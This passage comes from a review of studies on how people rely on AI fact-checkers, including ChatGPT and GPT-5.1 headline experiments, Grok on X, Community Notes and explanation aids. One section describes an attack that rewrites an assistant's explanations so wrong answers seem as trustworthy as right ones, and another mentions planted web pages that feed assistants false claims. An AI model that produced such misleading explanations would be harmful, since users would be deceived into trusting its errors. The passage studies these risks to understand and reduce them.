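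The harm came from particular verdicts. ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by almost 13 points, while belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. People may have taken "unsure" to mean the story could well be true, but two headlines are too few to support a firm conclusion.

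People who pressed the button to see a fact-check were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. DeVerna and colleagues point out that people chose which fact-checks to see and may have clicked on stories they already found believable, so this result doesn't show that correct verdicts increased belief.

DeVerna has since called the experiment's version of ChatGPT outdated, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. A better model changes the average result a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after discussing each one with the chatbot. The chatbot judged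 80% to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on its version and on whether the headlines were true.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

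A wrong verdict on a true headline thus cost about as much trust as a right one gained. If the chatbot is right about a share a of the true headlines and wrong about the rest, the first experiment's figures give an average change in trust of

0.93a − 0.96(1 − a).

This is positive when a is above about 51%. At 85% accuracy, trust in true headlines rises by 0.65 on average. ChatGPT 3.5 was right about only three of the seven true headlines on which it took a position, and at that accuracy the formula gives a loss of 0.15. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the disappointing 2024 result came mostly from the model's errors rather than from any reluctance to accept its verdicts.

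People who followed ChatGPT 3.5 when it called true headlines false relied on it too much, since they would have done better to ignore it. The GPT-5.1 results are harder to call overreliance, because people who follow a chatbot that is right 85% of the time may still end up with more accurate beliefs than they would have had alone, even though they will be wrong when it is wrong. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on cascades, people gave a fairly accurate AI too little weight. Following a good advisor is still dangerous because an attacker can choose which questions it gets wrong, and nothing in these results suggests that people notice when that happens.

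The exact numbers warrant caution. Nobody rated the headlines twice without talking to the chatbot, so some of the change may be second thoughts, although these wouldn't normally follow the verdict in both directions. The evidence may also have been confusing for the headlines that misled GPT-5.1. The chatbot's task was easier than checking fresh rumours, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and it was instructed to cite such sites where possible. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models did better when they were given good evidence.

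The newer experiments did not replicate the finding about unsure verdicts. When the chatbot called false headlines "unverifiable", trust in them fell in both experiments. Trust in true headlines with that label fell in the first experiment and rose slightly in the second.

Politics mattered less than He, Horne and Nevo had expected. Apart from fact-checking sites, one version of their chatbot used only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Yet people generally moved towards the verdict even when the chatbot's political leaning differed from their own. The main exception was true news that did not suit their side, which they accepted less readily from a chatbot they saw as politically distant.

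The name of a well-known AI assistant may divide people more than a list of outlets does. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

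The most practical comparison for an AI advisor is with a search engine, since people could use one instead. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of misinformation in Chinese, people judged 140 claims with the help of the search engine Baidu, GPT-4o, or GPT-4o with web retrieval. Across four levels of education and two sets of claims, GPT-4o with retrieval beat Baidu in all eight comparisons, by between 2 and 12 percentage points. The largest gain was in the group that had done worst with Baidu, whose accuracy rose from 69% to 81%. GPT-4o without retrieval did worse than Baidu in two of the eight comparisons, although the paper describes it as consistently better.

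The advantage doesn't carry over to every subject. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a medical study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. They did no better than people who used their ordinary resources, and worse than the models did alone. The problem arose in the conversation between the person and the model, so testing the model by itself would not have found it.

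### Explanations, passages and warnings

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use an assistant's explanations to hide its mistakes rather than help people catch them. The attack leaves the wrong answer unchanged and alters only the explanation, to make it sound as convincing as possible. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with these explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones.

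The most effective explanations resembled an expert's work, combining citations or statistics with a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. Participants were easiest to mislead on more difficult questions and in fields that depend on facts, such as medicine, and harder to mislead in mathematics and law. Those who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. These findings fit Goldman's warning that a novice who can't assess an argument's premises will judge the arguer's performance instead.

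Fan and colleagues also tracked participants' trust from one task to the next. Trust depended mainly on the current explanation, but it fell gradually when people repeatedly spotted misleading explanations, and a run of honest ones restored it. A shopper who catches an assistant in one mistake may therefore trust it again after a few good answers. However, participants were rating their trust, and people may be more careful with their own money.

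Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check an AI's answers. They gave 162 people 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that simple search software picked as the best matches for the answer. The last group saw an explanation from a second AI.

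The published averages are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. If 70% of the answers are right, and a group accepts a share A of all the answers and judges a share C of them correctly, then the share of wrong answers it accepts is

½ + (A − C)/0.6.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
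| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read explanations were much worse at catching errors. They seem to have been faster mostly because they agreed with the AI. This is the clearest evidence of overreliance among these studies, because reading the article or a few paragraphs from it would have exposed many of the errors they missed.

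Overall accuracy can completely hide this problem. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been right 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the full-article group and 84% for the paragraph group, but it would still have missed six in ten errors. For someone checking shops, missing a fraud usually costs more than passing over a good shop, so the paragraphs would be the better aid even though they made people a little too suspicious.

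Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. This was not a fair test of its explanations, although it sometimes objected to the answer anyway. An AI that gave arguments for and against each answer might mislead people less. Earlier research that they cite suggests that presenting both sides reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it.

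People who saw the explanations gave the AI behind the original answers a trust score of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article and 4.3 for those with paragraphs. However, they did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted their own aids. The three aids led to similar accuracy on simple facts. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with explanations, probably because the relevant details were in several places.

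Blanchard and colleagues found a similar pattern across other experiments. Links to sources reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the easiest aid for a company to add, but its effects are weak and mixed. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising. For example, Podqi found that assistants sometimes invent regional websites for brands, and a warning about that might help shoppers more than a reminder that any answer could be wrong. None of the reviewed studies tested such a warning on shoppers.

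Most of these experiments record only a person's final decision, so the researchers have to guess whether participants felt doubt or checked anything. Asking participants afterwards doesn't solve this. In one experiment the review covers, car buyers found AI search more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Showing users the source passage or a link helps them catch an assistant that misreads a page, but it does little to protect them from a page that contains false claims. In the CSIRO experiment, the article was always right, so anyone who compared the answer with it could find the mistake. In a planted-page attack like those in SearchGEO, the page itself contains the false claim. A user who follows the link will find that the assistant reported it faithfully, and may come away more confident.

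### A month of practice with an AI

Showing that people lose skill requires following them over time. The study that comes closest is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 105 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, and 67 remained after dropouts and failed attention checks.

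Each person took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged several new items alone. The chatbot used GPT-4o and Google search, and the researchers instructed it to persuade people of the right answer. Beforehand, they had removed the six items it got wrong, so participants practised with a more reliable advisor than they would have in ordinary use.

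On the items they discussed, people's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. On the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy without help was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the drop came from fake items. People did not get better at recognizing real items, as they should have if they had simply become more inclined to call everything real.

The study had no control group, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge. All participants used the chatbot, so nobody knows how they would have done after a month of the same task without it. They might have grown bored or tired, and the judgments that got worse came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes. The fakes in week 4 may also have been harder to spot, since there were only 49 items in the study.

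The judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because people made them before using the chatbot that day. Accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is compatible with no change and with a serious loss. The study shows that the chatbot helped people while they had it, but gives no sign that a month of its help taught them to manage alone. It doesn't show that the chatbot made them worse, because it had no comparison group doing the same task without AI.

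The participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Rani and colleagues put 27% of them in a group that began sceptical and came to believe the AI was teaching them something. Another participant noticed the opposite, saying of the chatbot's checks, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive". The researchers use that person's remarks to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence, so their categories are rather loose.

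Some kinds of conversation may teach more than others. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. The researchers looked at 21 such conversational habits, and with that many comparisons a few will look meaningful by chance. Still, the idea is plausible and easy to test. Companies may have to choose between teaching people well and seeming helpful at the time, because the assistant that teaches best may be the one people find least helpful during the conversation.

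### Who asks Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can ask Grok about a post by tagging the bot in a reply, and the question and answer are public. This gives researchers a record of real trust judgments that private chatbots don't provide. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In a later version of their paper, they report 1.56 million. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the site, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*.

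Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. They classified 17.8% as requests to verify something, a larger share than Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams used different definitions and covered different languages. Another 36.6% asked for information. Grok's typical reply had only 44 views, so most of its verdicts reached few people besides the person who asked.

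In the sample, 76.8% of users had asked Grok only once, which Bobek and colleagues take as a sign that adoption was wide but shallow. That figure probably understates repeated use because they sampled replies rather than users, so a person who asked often may appear only once. If the sample had included one reply in ten, for example, a person who had asked Grok ten times and appeared in the sample would have had a 59% chance of appearing only once.

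These counts show that many people find it natural to ask an AI for a verdict in the middle of an argument. They don't show overreliance, because some people ask to mock the person who posted, and others may read the answer and disbelieve it.

The quality of the verdicts is uncertain, partly because the questions are hard enough that professional fact-checkers often disagree. In the latest version of Renault and colleagues' paper, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. An earlier version, with 100 posts, reported 54.5% for Grok and 64% for the fact-checkers. On the newer figures, Grok seems to agree with a typical fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would.

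### When no other check is at hand

X has a correction system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, matched these notes with 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. No one had written a note on 84.4% of the posts, and only 3.3% had a note on display.

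Notes also came later than Grok's answers, which usually took about a minute. When the first person asked Grok, only 55 of the posts already displayed a note that was still there when the researchers collected their data. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Bobek and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier. In their data, people had asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note before that note appeared.

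Part of the gap arises because X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post, however highly people rate them. The notes therefore don't help someone who wrongly doubts a true story. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true, and volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on these posts. But 93% of the posts that Grok called false displayed no correction either.

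The 84.4% figure shows that most people who asked Grok were not ignoring a correction on the page in front of them. A newspaper or fact-checking site may still have covered some of the claims, and users could have searched for that coverage. The researchers also had to leave out posts that had disappeared by August 2026, and the posters may have deleted some of those because others had corrected them.

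Depending on an AI when the alternative is a guess is different from giving up a skill or ignoring a better source. The volunteers in Loru and colleagues' study judged news sites poorly, and people who do as poorly have little skill to lose by asking an assistant. By Hardwig's reasoning, they can sensibly take its word if they have grounds to think it investigated the site.

Grok's answers often gave little evidence for their verdicts. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts, and its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is some reassurance, but two models can make the same mistake. xAI can also change which sources Grok relies on, as it did in February 2025, and users with no other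 way to check are the least likely to notice.

Surveys suggest that many people who use chatbots for news doubt what they read. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 2% of US adults said they often got news from AI chatbots, 7% said sometimes and 16% rarely. Only 24% of these users found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. These figures don't show whether such doubts lead anyone to check. The most distrustful people may also be missing from the figures because they avoid chatbots. In a 2026 Pew survey of people who do not use chatbots, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason and another 30% as a minor one.

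### AI-written corrections that people must approve

People and AI can also share the work. X lets outside developers run software that writes Community Notes, which then need the same approval from human raters as any other note. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built such software and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched for evidence, decided whether a note was worth writing and submitted 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts.

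Raters on X preferred AI-written notes to human-written ones. Those near the political centre rated AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the advantage was smaller among those on the right. Raters were more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources and used neutral language. X labels AI notes, so raters knew which ones they were.

Yet X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would have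 qualified for display could have been due to chance.

The software's one clear weakness was writing notes that weren't needed. Raters who found fault with a note gave this reason in 37% of cases for AI notes and 26% for human ones, often because the AI had corrected a joke. A person who shares the joke's culture will see that it needs no correction, which is one reason to keep people in the process. Another is that a bad note normally stays hidden unless people with different politics approve it, a filter that is missing when an assistant answers one user in private.

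The ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was true. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, neutral language and citations also made false explanations convincing. Li and Bakker found that the AI's sources came from outlets with somewhat better ratings for factual reporting, but they did not have experts check the notes themselves.

It is unclear whether AI advisors are displacing the volunteers who write Community Notes. He, Horne and Nevo cite early work by Renault and colleagues in which the arrival of Grok and Perplexity on X coincided with less use of Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found that posts where users asked Grok more questions were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. Both findings can be true, because a comparison between posts would not show volunteers losing interest in the whole system.

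The volunteers' notes are also not fully separate from AI. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok. Li and Bakker also cite a May 2026 report by Alexios Mantzarlis that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes. People still decide which notes appear, but they can vote only on notes that a person or bot has already written.
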